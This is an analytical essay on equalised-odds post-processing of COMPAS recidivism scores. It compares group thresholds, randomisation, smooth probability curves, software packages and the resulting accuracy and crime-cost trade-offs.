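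The label-only rule also exposes far more people to chance. Under the decile rule, the draw affects 285 people, about 5 percent of the two groups. Under the label-only rule, it affects every flagged black defendant and every unflagged white defendant, which is 3,774 people, or 61 percent. A white defendant who scored 1 is as likely to gain a flag as one who scored 4, and a black defendant who scored 10 is as likely to lose a flag as one who scored 5.

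A further weakness appears when the two errors are given different weights. The upper edge of the overlap now has only one corner between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the linear programme has few rules to choose from. The best rule with equal odds is to flag nobody if a wrongful flag is weighted more than about 1.4 times as heavily as a missed reoffender, and to flag everybody if a missed reoffender is weighted more than about 1.8 times as heavily as a wrongful flag. Someone who took Blackstone's ratio of ten to one literally would therefore flag nobody. An agency that can get the decile scores should use them, because they offer more corners and so allow a stricter or more lenient policy that still relies on prediction.

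### The group that sets the common point

For any given FPR, the highest TPR that all groups can reach is set by the group whose curve is lowest there. The best curve for an equalised odds rule therefore follows whichever group's curve is lowest, switching where the curves cross. At the chosen FPR, the group with the lowest curve keeps the best rule its score allows, and the other groups' TPRs have to be reduced to match.

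With the decile scores, the limit on the rates achievable for black defendants determines the common point, and matching it lowers the TPR for white defendants by less than half a percentage point. With the labels alone, the point for black defendants limits the overlap between the two groups' achievable rates on the left, and the point for white defendants limits it on the right. The common point is where these limits cross, so it lies on the edge of what is achievable for both groups.

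A different score can reverse the groups' roles. Fairlearn is an open-source Python library for measuring and reducing unfairness in predictions. An old Fairlearn tutorial, *Binary Classification on COMPAS dataset*, applies the method to ProPublica's defendants but replaces the COMPAS score with one from a simple statistical model. White defendants have the lower curve at the chosen point, so the rule has to move black defendants well below their own curve to match. For black defendants, the adjusted rule ignores the score in 26 percent of cases and flags the person with probability 0.142. In the rest it applies cuts of about 0.57 or 0.58 on the model's 0-to-1 scale. The cut for white defendants is about 0.52.

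Oddly, a black defendant with the lowest possible score still has an almost 4 percent chance of being flagged, and one with the highest possible score has a 22 percent chance of not being flagged. For white defendants, the outcome is certain at both scores. Among defendants the tutorial set aside for testing, the rule brought the FPRs to 15.4 percent for black and 15.8 percent for white defendants, and the TPRs to 34.0 and 37.3 percent. The TPRs had been 66.1 and 42.4 percent before the adjustment, so the rule narrowed the gap largely by failing to flag many more of the black defendants who reoffended.

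The more groups there are, the worse the predictions for some of them may have to become. Fairlearn's current user guide gives an example that predicts hospital readmission for patients in six racial categories. Asian patients have the highest curve, and the resulting rule ignores the score in 45 percent of their cases, compared with 31 percent for Hispanic patients and 7 percent for white patients. The guide describes this as "leveling down", a term from philosophy for making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. It also warns that a built-in chance of a positive prediction, regardless of the person's features, is unacceptable in some settings, which probably include criminal courts.

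Randomisation can lower a group's ROC curve but cannot raise it. Hardt and colleagues prove that retraining the model with fairness in mind would still do no better if the score is already the best possible estimate of risk from the available information, including the person's group. In that case, the most accurate rule with equal odds uses only the score, the group and a random draw. For an imperfect score, they show that the extra loss is at most proportional to the distance between its ROC curves and those of the ideal score.

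Experiments by Cruz and Hardt support this. They trained about 11,000 models on census and medical survey data, many with methods designed to reduce differences in error rates. The most accurate model, with its thresholds adjusted by group, matched or beat every alternative at every size of gap. They left out the COMPAS data, citing problems with how it was collected. COMPAS is unlikely to be close to an ideal score, so a county could gain from a better score, but it would have less reason to expect a gain from a more elaborate adjustment.

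### Software for the adjustment

Free packages that carry out the method include Fairlearn, IBM's AIF360, and Cruz and Hardt's error-parity. The Alan Turing Institute's reference page *Equalised Odds Post-Processing* refers readers to the first two and gives recidivism scoring as an example use. All three packages fit the rule to past cases with known outcomes and groups. To decide a new case, they need only the person's group and their score or label. None needs the COMPAS questionnaire or formula, but an agency would have to record each defendant's race and give it to the program.

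| | Fairlearn | AIF360 | error-parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction it adjusts | Score | Label | Score |
| Number of groups | Two or more | Two | Two or more |
| Costs of the two errors | Choice of two accuracy measures | Fixed | User sets them |
| Permitted gap | None | None | User sets it |

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer takes a model that produces scores, finds the hull for each group, and by default tries a grid of 1,000 FPR values to find the best common point. For each group it returns two thresholds and the probability of using each. If a group's curve is too high, it also returns the probability of ignoring the score. The user can ask for the highest accuracy or the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR, but cannot set other weights for false positives and false negatives. Version 0.13 introduced a tolerance for gaps, but according to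 Fairlearn it does not apply to equalised odds.

IBM's AIF360 solves the label-only problem in *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), using a linear programme in the four probabilities described above. The programme minimises FPR minus TPR, summed over the two groups, which gives both groups and both error rates equal weight, however many people each involves. For the Broward labels, this gives the same common point of (0.383, 0.616). An agency that has the decile scores would lose information by using this tool.

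The code multiplies the number of people in a category by the required share, rounds down, and changes that many randomly chosen labels, rather than making a separate random choice for each person. This works well on the full Broward data and makes the result depend less on chance. But a court that ran the program on one defendant at a time would see no effect, because 19.4 percent of one person rounds down to zero. The share for flagged black defendants would also round down to zero, so the original gap would remain.

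The third package, error_parity, follows the linear programme with a tolerance. Its *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer* lists the inputs: a function that produces scores, the true outcomes, a group number for each person, a cost for each kind of error, and the largest gap allowed. The package also accepts scores already calculated by another system, which suits a commercial product such as COMPAS. According to error_parity's *Core concepts*, the resulting rule mixes at most two thresholds for each group and adds a lottery that ignores the score if the target lies below the hull. Of the three packages, error_parity best suits a county that has decile scores, has a view on how serious each kind of error is relative to the other, and can accept a small gap.

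### Changing as few decisions as possible

Many different rules can reach the common point, as the two ways of sparing 23 white defendants showed. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, choose among such rules to keep the number of randomly altered decisions low. Their method first finds the best target rates for each group from the hulls, then searches for the rule that reaches those targets with the fewest changes. The targets can satisfy several fairness conditions at once, including approximate predictive parity, within a tolerance.

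The second step starts from a base rule on the edge of the group's hull. This rule is either a single threshold or a mix of two neighbouring ones. If the target lies below the edge, the method adds noise using either AntiDiagonal or LabelFlipping. With probability λ, AntiDiagonal discards the base rule's decision and flags the person with a fixed probability c. LabelFlipping removes each of the base rule's flags with one probability and flags each unflagged person with another. Jiang and Dobriban describe the two as mathematically equivalent, and the methods performed about equally well in tests.

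For AntiDiagonal, the required amount of noise follows from the rates:

λ = 1 − (target TPR − target FPR) / (base TPR − base FPR).

The difference between TPR and FPR measures how far a point lies above the diagonal, so λ is the fraction of that height the group has to lose. If the base rule flags a share s of the group, the share of decisions that change is λ × [s(1 − c) + (1 − s)c]. The first term in the brackets covers people who lose a flag, and the second covers people who gain one. Each starting point along the edge requires its own values of λ and c, so the method checks every starting point and keeps the one that changes the fewest decisions.

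In the Broward decile example, black defendants are already at a corner of their hull and need no changes. For white defendants, λ is between 1 and 2 percent, which alters about 20 decisions. This count understates the full adjustment because it starts after the groups have separate thresholds. It leaves out the roughly 630 people whose labels differ from those under the original cut at 5, and it also excludes the coin toss for white defendants with a score of 4, which is part of the base rule. The same caution applies to the result Jiang and Dobriban report for ProPublica's data, changes to about 6 percent of decisions, using a score they trained themselves.

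The method also counts only how many decisions change, not whose they are. The added noise can affect anyone in the group, including people with very high or very low scores, and the paper leaves restricting it to part of the group for future work. A county might well prefer to change a few more decisions if they all concerned people near the threshold.

An agency can set a separate limit on how many of its present labels change. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) presents a general method for randomised decisions that can cap the share of cases where the new rule disagrees with an existing one. If the existing rule were the cut at 5, all 630 or so changed labels would count towards the cap. The method also allows more than two outcomes, so in principle it could work with COMPAS's low, medium and high bands instead of a single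 flag.

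## Four groups at once, and probabilities that rise with the score

Jiang and Dobriban choose among rules with the same error rates by counting how many decisions each one changes. Small and colleagues look at how a rule treats people whose scores are close together. They object to giving everyone between two thresholds the same chance of being flagged, and propose a chance that rises with the score. In their COMPAS study they divide defendants by sex as well as race, so the study also shows what happens when an agency tries to equalise errors across four groups at once.

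### Thresholds for four groups

Small and colleagues take the raw COMPAS scores in ProPublica's data and rescale them to run from 0 to 100. The four groups are white men, white women, black men and black women. Raw scores are finer than deciles, so the thresholds can move in smaller steps. The scale is also different, so a cut at 48 does not correspond to a cut between the fourth and fifth deciles.

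For each group, the study starts from the single cut that gives the most correct labels. With those four cuts, the equalised odds measure is 0.148. The paper defines the difference between any two groups on either rate, but it does not explain how it gets one figure from several such differences. If 0.148 is the largest difference, it means a gap of 14.8 percentage points. Either way, it is not comparable with ProPublica's gap of 21.4 points, because the groups, the scores and the rule are all different.

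Black men have the lowest ROC curve at the best common point, so they keep a single cut and the other three groups need a lottery. With fixed randomisation, the search gives these rules:

| Group | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Chance of a flag in between | Correct labels | Equalised odds measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 24 | 41 | 11.6% | 67.400% | 0.00024 |
| White women | 7 | 37 | 4.8% | 67.595% | 0.00014 |
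| Black women | 35 | 58 | 93.0% | 67.549% | 0.00016 |
| Black men | 48 | 48 | none | not listed | baseline |

The measure falls from 0.148 to a few ten-thousandths, but the four rules are very different. At a score of 40, a black man is never flagged, a white man has an 11.6 percent chance of being flagged, a black woman has a 93 percent chance, and a white woman is always flagged. Within each race, the rules start flagging most women at a lower score than most men. A single decile cut gave men and women nearly equal error rates in the Broward data, but that comparison used another scale and did not separate the races, so the two results need not conflict.

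The tiny values in the last column are almost certainly averages over many draws, like those for the decile rule. A measure of 0.0002 is 0.02 of a percentage point, but in ProPublica's counts a single white reoffender accounts for 0.10 of a percentage point of the white TPR, even before the group is split by sex.

A close fit is also easy to get, because each randomised group has three adjustable numbers (two thresholds and a probability) and only two rates to match. The paper reports no test on defendants whose records weren't used to choose the thresholds, so its results show how closely the search can fit these data but not how well the thresholds would work for the next year's defendants. Small and colleagues say their code is public, which should make such a test easy to add.

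### What is wrong with a flat chance

Small and colleagues make three objections to fixed randomisation. One is that it ignores differences in score within the range where the decision is in doubt. Every white man who scores between 24 and 41 has the same 11.6 percent chance of being flagged, although those at the top of that range are almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom.

The chance also jumps at the thresholds. For a white man, it goes from 11.6 to 100 percent when his score reaches 41. In the study's credit example, a white borrower with a credit score of 25 has a 50 percent chance of a loan, while one with 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default. A borrower with 49.5 also has a 50 percent chance, although the borrower with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. Jumps matter more when scores contain mistakes. Small and colleagues cite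 a Mr Rodriguez, whom a parole board wrongly turned down because of an error in his COMPAS analysis.

These two objections rest on individual fairness, the requirement that similar people face similar chances of a flag. The remaining objection rests on a new condition, which Small and colleagues call *individual odds*: every chance of a flag that occurs at some score in one group must also occur at some score in each of the others. The rules above fail this condition because the 93 percent chance that many black women face and the 11.6 percent chance that white men face each occur in only one of those two groups.

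Small and colleagues call individual odds a relatively weak notion, and their complaint based on it is their least persuasive. The matching chances may occur at very different scores and apply to very different numbers of people. A non-random threshold in every group also satisfies the condition, since everyone's chance of a flag is then 0 or 1. No white man has a 93 percent chance of a flag, but it is hard to say how that wrongs white men.

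The objections don't apply equally to a county that has only deciles. Under the rule worked out earlier for Broward, the lottery covers only white defendants who score 4, so it never gives the same chance to defendants with different recorded scores. The jump in probability remains, because a white defendant who scores 3 is never flagged and one who scores 4 has a 92 percent chance of being flagged. The county could soften the jump by letting the chance rise over several deciles, but it would then decide more cases by lot.

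### Building a chance that rises with the score

The remedy is preferential randomisation, which keeps two thresholds for each group but joins them with a curve φ(r), the chance of a flag at score r. The curve must start at 0 at the lower threshold t₀, reach 1 at the upper threshold t₁, never fall, and have no jumps. Small and colleagues also require the area under the curve between the thresholds to equal the area under the flat line it replaces.

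The simplest curve that meets all of this consists of two straight pieces. Write w for the distance between the thresholds, p for the average chance between them, and q for 1 − p. Let the pieces meet at height p, at a score τ that we have to find. The area under the lower piece is a triangle, p(τ − t₀)/2. The area under the upper piece is a trapezium, (1 + p)(t₁ − τ)/2. The flat line encloses a rectangle with area pw, so

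p(τ − t₀)/2 + (1 + p)(t₁ − τ)/2 = pw.

Solving for τ gives τ = t₀ + qw. The curve is then

φ(r) = 0 if r < t₀

φ(r) = p(r − t₀) / (qw) if t₀ ≤ r < τ

φ(r) = 1 − q(t₁ − r) / (pw) if τ ≤ r < t₁

φ(r) = 1 if r ≥ t₁.

This is the version in the paper's appendix. The main text has a misprint in the lower piece that would make the chance of a flag negative. The cubic formula there also has errors, and its upper piece does not reach 1 at the upper threshold, so anyone using these curves should rederive them.

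For white men, the search with this curve gives thresholds of 20 and 43 and a p of 0.194. The two pieces of the curve meet at 20 + 0.806 × 23, or about 38.5. The chances compare as follows.

| Score of a white man | Fixed randomisation | Two-piece linear curve |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0% | 2% |
| 30 | 12% | 10% |
| 38 | 12% | 19% |
| 40 | 12% | 46% |
| 41 | 100% | 64% |
| 42 | 100% | 82% |
| 43 | 100% | 100% |

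The chance rises by about one percentage point for each point of score up to 38.5, then by 18 percentage points for each of the last four and a half points.

Small and colleagues measure this steepness with the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest number L for which

|φ(r₁) − φ(r₂)| ≤ L × |r₁ − r₂|

holds for every pair of scores. In words, two people whose scores differ by one point can never differ by more than L in their chance of a flag. For a curve without jumps, L is the steepest slope. A jump has no finite L, because two scores can be as close together as we like and still lie on either side of it. The two-piece curve has slopes of p/(qw) and q/(pw), and L is the larger. (An appendix attaches these slopes to the wrong pieces, which does not affect the maximum.) For white men the upper piece is steeper:

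L = 0.806 / (0.194 × 23) = 0.181,

which agrees with the paper's table. The same calculation reproduces its values for white women, 0.073, and black women, 0.109.

A finite L limits only how fast the probability changes with the score. Individual fairness also depends on whether COMPAS gives similar people similar scores. If the score itself has a Lipschitz constant, the constant for the whole process, from person to probability, is at most the product of the two. Nobody outside the company can work out the constant for COMPAS, because the formula is secret. If changing one answer on the questionnaire moves the raw score a long way, the probability can still change a lot, even with a smooth curve.

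The study also tries three smoother shapes. The quadratic curve rises gently near both thresholds but has a corner where its pieces meet. The cubic curve has no corners and makes two S-shaped rises, levelling off between them at height p. The fourth-order curve is a single smooth rise, which works only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, since it would otherwise dip or overshoot.

### Equal areas do not give equal error rates

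Small and colleagues use the equal-area condition to argue that a curve preserves the group fairness of the flat line it replaces. The condition keeps the average chance the same across the scores between the thresholds, but error rates are averages across people, and some scores are more common than others. Reoffenders and non-reoffenders are also distributed differently across the scores, as they must be if the score predicts anything.

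Suppose, as an invented example, that a group's thresholds are 20 and 40 and p is 0.5, so that the linear curve is a straight line. Between the thresholds are 100 non-reoffenders (60 with a score of 25 and 40 with a score of 35) and 100 reoffenders (40 with a score of 25 and 60 with a score of 35). A flat 50 percent chance flags 50 of each on average. The line gives a 25 percent chance at 25 and a 75 percent chance at 35, so on average it flags 45 of the non-reoffenders and 55 of the reoffenders. The area under the line is the same as under the flat chance, but the FPR is lower and the TPR is higher. This is an improvement for the group taken alone, but it moves the group away from the common point, which reopens the gap.

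The curve gives the same rule as one in which the agency draws a cut at random for each person and flags that person if they score at or above it, where φ(r) is the chance that the cut falls at or below r. For white men, the linear curve amounts to drawing a cut between 20 and 38.5 with a probability of 19.4 percent, and between 38.5 and 43 with a probability of 80.6 percent. A group's error rates are the average of the rates at all the cuts that the agency might draw. Equal areas guarantee only that the average cut stays the same, at t₀ + qw.

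The thresholds therefore have to be found again for each type of curve, and the study does this. White men go from 24 and 41 with the flat line to 18 and 46 with the quadratic curve. The average cuts barely change, as the paper's thresholds and probabilities show:

| Average cut | White men | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 39.0 | 35.6 | 36.6 | 48 |
| Linear | 38.5 | 34.8 | 35.8 | 48 |
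| Quadratic | 38.6 | 34.9 | 35.8 | 48 |
| Cubic | 38.6 | 35.8 | 36.3 | 30 |
| Fourth order | 38.5 | 34.9 | 35.9 | 48 |

In the cubic row, the paper lists a single cut at 30 for black men, which is very probably a copying error for 48. A cut at 30 would flag far more black men than the other rules do while leaving the remaining groups unchanged, so the error rates could not match to within a few ten-thousandths. The text accompanying the results gives 48 for this group, and 30 is the cut for Hispanic borrowers throughout the paper's credit table. The 2023 preprint by Small and colleagues contains the same entry.

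After the new search, the curves do about as well as the flat line. The equalised odds measure lies between 0.00002 and 0.00024 for every curve and group. Accuracy changes by less than 0.03 percentage points within any group, or less than one defendant. Small and colleagues write in their introduction that the curves improve performance, but it would be fairer to say that they make no measurable difference. For white men and white women, the flat line has the highest accuracy in the table.

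They also suggest that the curves serve public safety better, because people at higher risk are more likely to be flagged. That is true in the middle of the range, but every version of the rule brings a group to nearly the same TPR, so each flags nearly the same share of the people who go on to reoffend. The linear curve flags more of the white men who score 40 than the flat rule does, but leaves unflagged some of those who score 41 or 42, all of whom the flat rule flags. A county that used the curves would have a more orderly rule, but should not expect fewer new offences.

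### How much gentler the curves are

The paper's constants let us compare each curve with the jump it replaces. The next table shows the most, in percentage points, that a one-point difference in score can change the chance of a flag.

| Group | Fixed | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 88 | 18 | 20 | 25 | 8 |
| White women | 95 | 7 | 13 | 51 | 8 |
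| Black women | 93 | 11 | 21 | 43 | 7 |
| Black men | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

(For white men under the quadratic curve, the paper prints a constant of 0.254, the same as in the cubic row. Its own thresholds and probability give 0.197.)

Some of these improvements are large. With the fourth-order curve, a one-point error in a white woman's score changes her chance by at most 8 percentage points, where the flat rule could change it by 95. The cubic curve helps her much less. Its thresholds are 33 and 91 with a p of 0.952, so her chance rises from zero to 95 percent in under three points, then slowly towards 100 percent over the next 55. This is hardly different from the flat rule, which jumps at 37. Small and colleagues acknowledge that L is guaranteed to be finite but may not be small. A continuous curve can therefore satisfy their definition of individual fairness and still treat two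 people three points apart almost as differently as a threshold would. Whether three points is a small difference depends on how much one mistaken answer changes the raw score, which Small and colleagues do not estimate.

A gentler curve also leaves a wider range of scores to chance. A curve that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of w must have a slope of at least 1/w somewhere, so halving that minimum means doubling the range of scores in which chance decides. For black women, the quadratic curve randomises decisions over 31 points, compared with 23 under the flat rule. Small and colleagues list rules that expose fewer people to chance as future work, and propose to find them by narrowing the distance between the thresholds. Minimising the number of people between the thresholds would be better, since a narrow range in the middle of the scale can contain more defendants than a wide one at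 the end.

The most serious problem is in the bottom row of the table. Black men, the largest of the four groups, get no curve and keep a plain cut at 48, so a man who scores 47 is never flagged and a man who scores 48 always is. That jump is bigger than any that fixed randomisation creates for the other groups. Small and colleagues conclude that the curves can satisfy equalised odds, individual fairness and individual odds together, but for black men the last two fail on the paper's own definitions. Their rule has no finite Lipschitz constant, and their chance of being flagged is always 0 or 1, while the other groups' chances now cover the whole range.

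This is difficult to repair, because black men's ROC curve sets the common point. A rule whose probabilities rise smoothly with the score averages the error rates of many cuts, and the average of several points on a bending ROC curve lies below the curve. Smoothing the rule for black men would therefore lower their TPR for a given FPR, and the TPR of the other three groups would have to fall to match. The loss might be small if the probabilities rose steeply, but then the rule would not be much gentler than a single cut. The study does not test a smooth rule. A similar problem will arise wherever one group's ROC curve sets the limit for the rest.

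Small and colleagues mention a further benefit, that defendants gain an incentive to lower their scores, but this seems doubtful for COMPAS. Defendants cannot change their criminal records or whether a parent went to jail, and since they answer part of the questionnaire themselves, the quickest way to lower a score may be to give a false answer.

### Like people, unlike outcomes

Even if a county adopted the gentlest curve available, two white men with identical records and scores could receive different labels. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) raises this concern about the method of Hardt and colleagues in its guide to reducing bias, and preferential randomisation does not resolve it.

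If two men have the same chance φ and their labels are drawn separately, the labels differ with probability 2φ(1 − φ). Under the flat rule for white men, φ is 0.116, so two men between the thresholds get different labels about one time in five. Under the linear curve, two men who both score 40 each have a 46 percent chance, so their labels differ about half the time. Any curve that goes from 0 to 100 percent without jumps must pass through 50 percent, and the lottery matters most for people near that point.

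Whether this counts as unfair depends on what "treatment" covers. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, give the usual definition of individual fairness for rules that involve chance. It requires that the *expected* decisions for two people differ by no more than a constant times the distance between their characteristics. For settings in which people can change their characteristics to get a better result, they prove that a fixed cut breaks this requirement whatever the constant, provided that a change in someone's characteristics always changes their score. A randomly drawn cut satisfies it if no small range of scores is too likely to contain the cut. This is the same as the limit on the slope of φ.

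So by the definition both papers use, a lottery is individually fair and a fixed threshold is not. Someone who cares about chances can accept that conclusion, because two men with equal chances have been treated equally, while a threshold between 47 and 48 treats people who hardly differ very differently. Someone who cares about outcomes will conclude the opposite, because a fixed threshold at least guarantees that people with the same score get the same label. This second view has considerable force when the label may affect whether a person waits for trial in jail, because the defendant has to live with the result of a single draw.

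An agency could try to satisfy both by drawing one cut at random for all white men instead of a separate one for each man. White men with the same score would then always get the same label. But under the flat rule the shared cut would be either 24 or 41, and neither puts white men at the common point, so the groups' error rates would differ after every draw and match only on average over many draws. Separate draws bring white men's error rates close to their targets because chance averages out over many individuals.

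Zuo and Khalili's work suggests a tidier way to choose the curve. They divide the range of possible cuts into small intervals and use a linear programme to find the probabilities that produce the fewest errors, with a ceiling on the probability in each interval. They add demographic parity as a further constraint. A group's FPR and TPR are also averages over the possible cuts, so equalised odds would fit into the same programme. An agency could then limit the steepness of the curve and find the most accurate rule within that limit, without choosing among four kinds of polynomial, though the rule would still be randomised.

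All of these comparisons are between people in the same group. Small and colleagues count two people as similar only if they share a race and a sex, reasoning that thresholds differ between groups. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it excludes the comparison a defendant might make first, with someone in another group who has the same score. With the linear curves, a score of 40 gives a white man a 46 percent chance of being flagged, a black woman 78 percent, a white woman 85 percent and a black man 0 percent. Smoother curves would change these percentages but not remove the differences, because the method brings the groups' error rates closer together by treating equal scores differently.

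## How much accuracy is lost

How much accuracy a county loses by closing the gap depends on what it would do otherwise. The natural comparison is ProPublica's cutoff of 5, although ProPublica chose it to analyse errors and it isn't the most accurate cutoff. A cutoff of 6 for all groups labels more people correctly, so the same adjustment loses more accuracy when compared with it. The least demanding comparison is with flagging nobody, which mislabels only the people who are rearrested.

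### Accuracy under each rule

Accuracy is the share of people labelled correctly. In ProPublica's data, a cut at 5 correctly labels 2,359 of 3,696 black defendants (990 + 1,369) and 1,644 of 2,454 white defendants (1,139 + 505), or 4,003 of 6,150 overall (65.1 percent). The accuracy of the other rules, calculated the same way, is as follows.

| Rule | Black defendants | White defendants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
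| Common cut at 5 | 63.8% | 67.0% | 65.1% |
| Common cut at 6 | 64.2% | about 68% | about 65.6% |
| Cuts at 6 (black) and 4 (white) | 64.2% | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| The same, but flagging only 92% of white defendants who score 4 | 64.2% | 64.8% | 64.4% |
| Randomising the finished labels | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Flagging nobody | 48.6% | 60.6% | 53.4% |

With a cut at 6 for black defendants and 4 for white defendants, 1,179 + 1,193 = 2,372 black defendants and 967 + 618 = 1,585 white defendants are labelled correctly. The total is 46 lower than with a common cut at 5, a loss of 0.7 percentage points in accuracy. Randomising the decision for white defendants who score 4 recovers about five of those 46 correct labels on average. With or without randomising, accuracy is a little over one percentage point lower than with a common cut at 6.

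These losses are small, and the smallest is hard to distinguish from zero. Replacing the single threshold of 5 with thresholds of 6 and 4 changes 650 labels, correcting some and making others wrong. With that many changed labels, chance alone would typically move the net result by about 25 in either direction. The net loss of 46 correct labels could therefore reflect a true loss of accuracy anywhere from almost nothing to 1.5 percentage points.

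The whole loss falls on white defendants. Raising the cut for black defendants from 5 to 6 improves their accuracy slightly, because a little over half of the black defendants who scored 5 did not reoffend. Lowering the cut for white defendants reduces theirs by 2.4 points. The two groups end up with almost the same accuracy, where before they were more than three points apart. Equalised odds does not require this. A group's accuracy is

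(1 − FPR) × (1 − base rate) + TPR × base rate,

so groups with the same error rates but different base rates can still differ. In this case 1 − FPR and TPR are both close to 64 percent, and the base rate hardly matters.

The accuracies of about 67.5 percent from Small and colleagues can't be added to the table, because the study gives no accuracy for the thresholds it started from. By "preserve accuracy", they mean that their curves are as accurate as fixed randomisation, whose accuracy already reflects any loss from the adjustment.

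### What the detail in the score is worth

Randomising the finished labels lowers accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, about five times as much as using a separate threshold for each group. Flagging nobody is correct 53.4 percent of the time. A threshold of 5 improves on that by 11.7 points, and randomising the labels loses almost a third of this improvement. For white defendants, randomising the labels is only one point more accurate than flagging nobody.

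The two approaches change a similar number of labels, so the difference in accuracy must come from whose labels they change. Suppose a share r of a set of people reoffended. Removing a flag from one of them at random corrects a mistake with probability 1 − r and creates one with probability r. The expected gain in correct labels is therefore 1 − 2r for removing a flag and 2r − 1 for adding one. Either change has little effect on accuracy when r is close to one half, but the loss grows as the score becomes more informative about the people concerned.

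| Change | Labels changed | Share who reoffended | Net effect on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove flags from black defendants who scored 5 | 365 | 48% | +13 |
| Add flags to white defendants who scored 4 | 262 | 40% | −54 |
| Remove flags from black defendants who scored 5 to 10 | 316 | 63% | −82 |
| Add flags to white defendants who scored 1 to 4 | 311 | 29% | −131 |

The first two rows make up the randomised decile rule and add up to −41. The last two make up the label-only rule and add up to −213. The difference of 172 labels is 2.8 percent of 6,150 people.

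The decile rule changes labels in the middle of the scale, where the odds of reoffending are closest to even, while the label-only rule spreads its changes over the whole scale. An agency that discards the deciles after labelling people, or a vendor that supplies only the label, would therefore turn a small loss of accuracy into a large one.

### Results with a different score

Jiang and Dobriban measured the loss on 5,278 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data, using their own score. To produce it, they trained a small neural network on facts such as age, sex, race, the seriousness of the charge, prior offences and time spent in jail. They used 30 percent of the records to train the network, 35 percent to fit the adjustments and the remaining 35 percent for testing. They averaged the results over 50 repetitions. Besides their own method, they tested one by Ruicheng Xian and Han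 Zhao that sets group-specific thresholds without randomisation.

| Requirement (largest gap allowed) | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 27 points | 19 points |
| Equal opportunity (10 points) | 68% | 14 points | 8 points |
| Equalised odds (5 points) | 67% | 9 points | 4 points |
| Demographic parity (5 points) | 67% | 4 points | 3 points |
| Demographic parity, equal TPRs, equal FPRs and predictive parity (5 points each) | 61% | 3 points | 5 points |

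The middle three rows use Xian and Zhao's thresholds. Halving the gap caused no detectable loss of accuracy, and reducing it further lowered accuracy by about one point, much the same as in the decile example. The thresholds fitted for equalised odds missed their 5-point target for the TPR, even on the records used to set them. Oddly, the thresholds set only to flag equal shares of both groups (demographic parity) came closer to equalised odds, at the same accuracy. This result is specific to these data and gives no reason to expect demographic parity to equalise error rates elsewhere.

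The last row is Jiang and Dobriban's own method. Its 7-point loss is the figure most likely to mislead, because the method meets four requirements at once, including that flagged people reoffend at similar rates in both groups. Equalising error rates alone lost far less accuracy. Jiang and Dobriban also calculated the best rates anyone could have chosen under the same requirements if they already knew the test outcomes. These gave 62 percent accuracy, so almost all of the loss comes from the requirements.

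The groups still differed by 5 percentage points in the share flagged and by 7 in the reoffending rate among flagged people. Among unflagged people, the difference in reoffending rates grew from 3 points to 15. Even these results required the random changes to about 6 percent of decisions.

Another method in the comparison also discards detail in the scores before making its adjustment. It effectively cuts each group at its median score, then flips some of the resulting labels at random. Its accuracy fell to 63 percent, and it left gaps of 25 points in the TPR and 21 in the FPR. The network's full scores contained enough information to do much better.

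### The cost in crime and detention

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but a county might not, since a wrongful flag could keep someone in jail who would have done no harm, while a missed reoffender may hurt someone. The errors in the accuracy figures break down as follows.

| Rule | Non-reoffenders flagged | Reoffenders not flagged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cut at 5 | 1,154 | 993 | 2,147 |
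| Cuts at 6 and 4 | 1,137 | 1,056 | 2,193 |
| The same, with randomisation at 4 | 1,123 | 1,065 | 2,188 |
| Randomising the finished labels | 1,258 | 1,102 | 2,360 |

Separate thresholds wrongly flag 17 fewer people but miss 63 more reoffenders, which lowers accuracy by 0.7 points. The number of missed reoffenders rises by 6 percent, partly because the new thresholds flag 80 fewer people overall. Someone who thinks a wrongful flag is about four times as bad as a missed reoffender would consider the trade roughly even, but would probably want higher thresholds for both groups anyway.

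Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used data from the same county to estimate how much violent crime would increase if the gap were closed. They treat the flag as a decision to detain. Detaining a person who would commit a violent crime with probability p if released has an expected benefit of p. It also does social and economic harm c, measured in crimes prevented. The total value of a rule is the sum of p − c over everyone it detains, which is largest when the rule detains exactly those people whose p is at least c, whatever their race.

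Requiring equal false positive rates (FPRs) generally rules out a single threshold for everyone, and the best remaining rule uses a different threshold for each group. To prove this, Corbett-Davies and colleagues start with a rule that detains some lower-risk people in a group while releasing some higher-risk ones. Releasing a lower-risk person reduces the FPR by more than detaining a higher-risk person increases it, because the lower-risk person is less likely to reoffend. Lower-risk detainees can therefore be replaced with a larger number of higher-risk people without changing the FPR. Each such swap prevents more crime, and swaps remain possible until the rule becomes a threshold. Their estimates therefore describe the smallest loss needed to meet each requirement.

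For the estimate, they used 3,377 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data who had either been arrested for a new violent crime within two years or spent two years out of custody without such an arrest. They replaced the COMPAS score with a logistic regression trained on the county's records without race. Each rule had to detain 30 percent of defendants, the share that COMPAS rates as medium or high risk for violence. They fitted the thresholds on 70 percent of the data, measured the results on the rest, and averaged over 100 random splits.

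| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal FPRs | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Every row compares a rule with a single threshold that detains the same number of people. The single threshold would detain 40 percent of black and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32 percent of black and 14 percent of white defendants. The row for equal FPRs shows what is lost by removing this last difference. If the equal-FPR rule applied to all 3,377 people, it would detain about 1,000, including roughly 140 whom the single threshold would have released. It would release an equal number of higher-risk people in their place.

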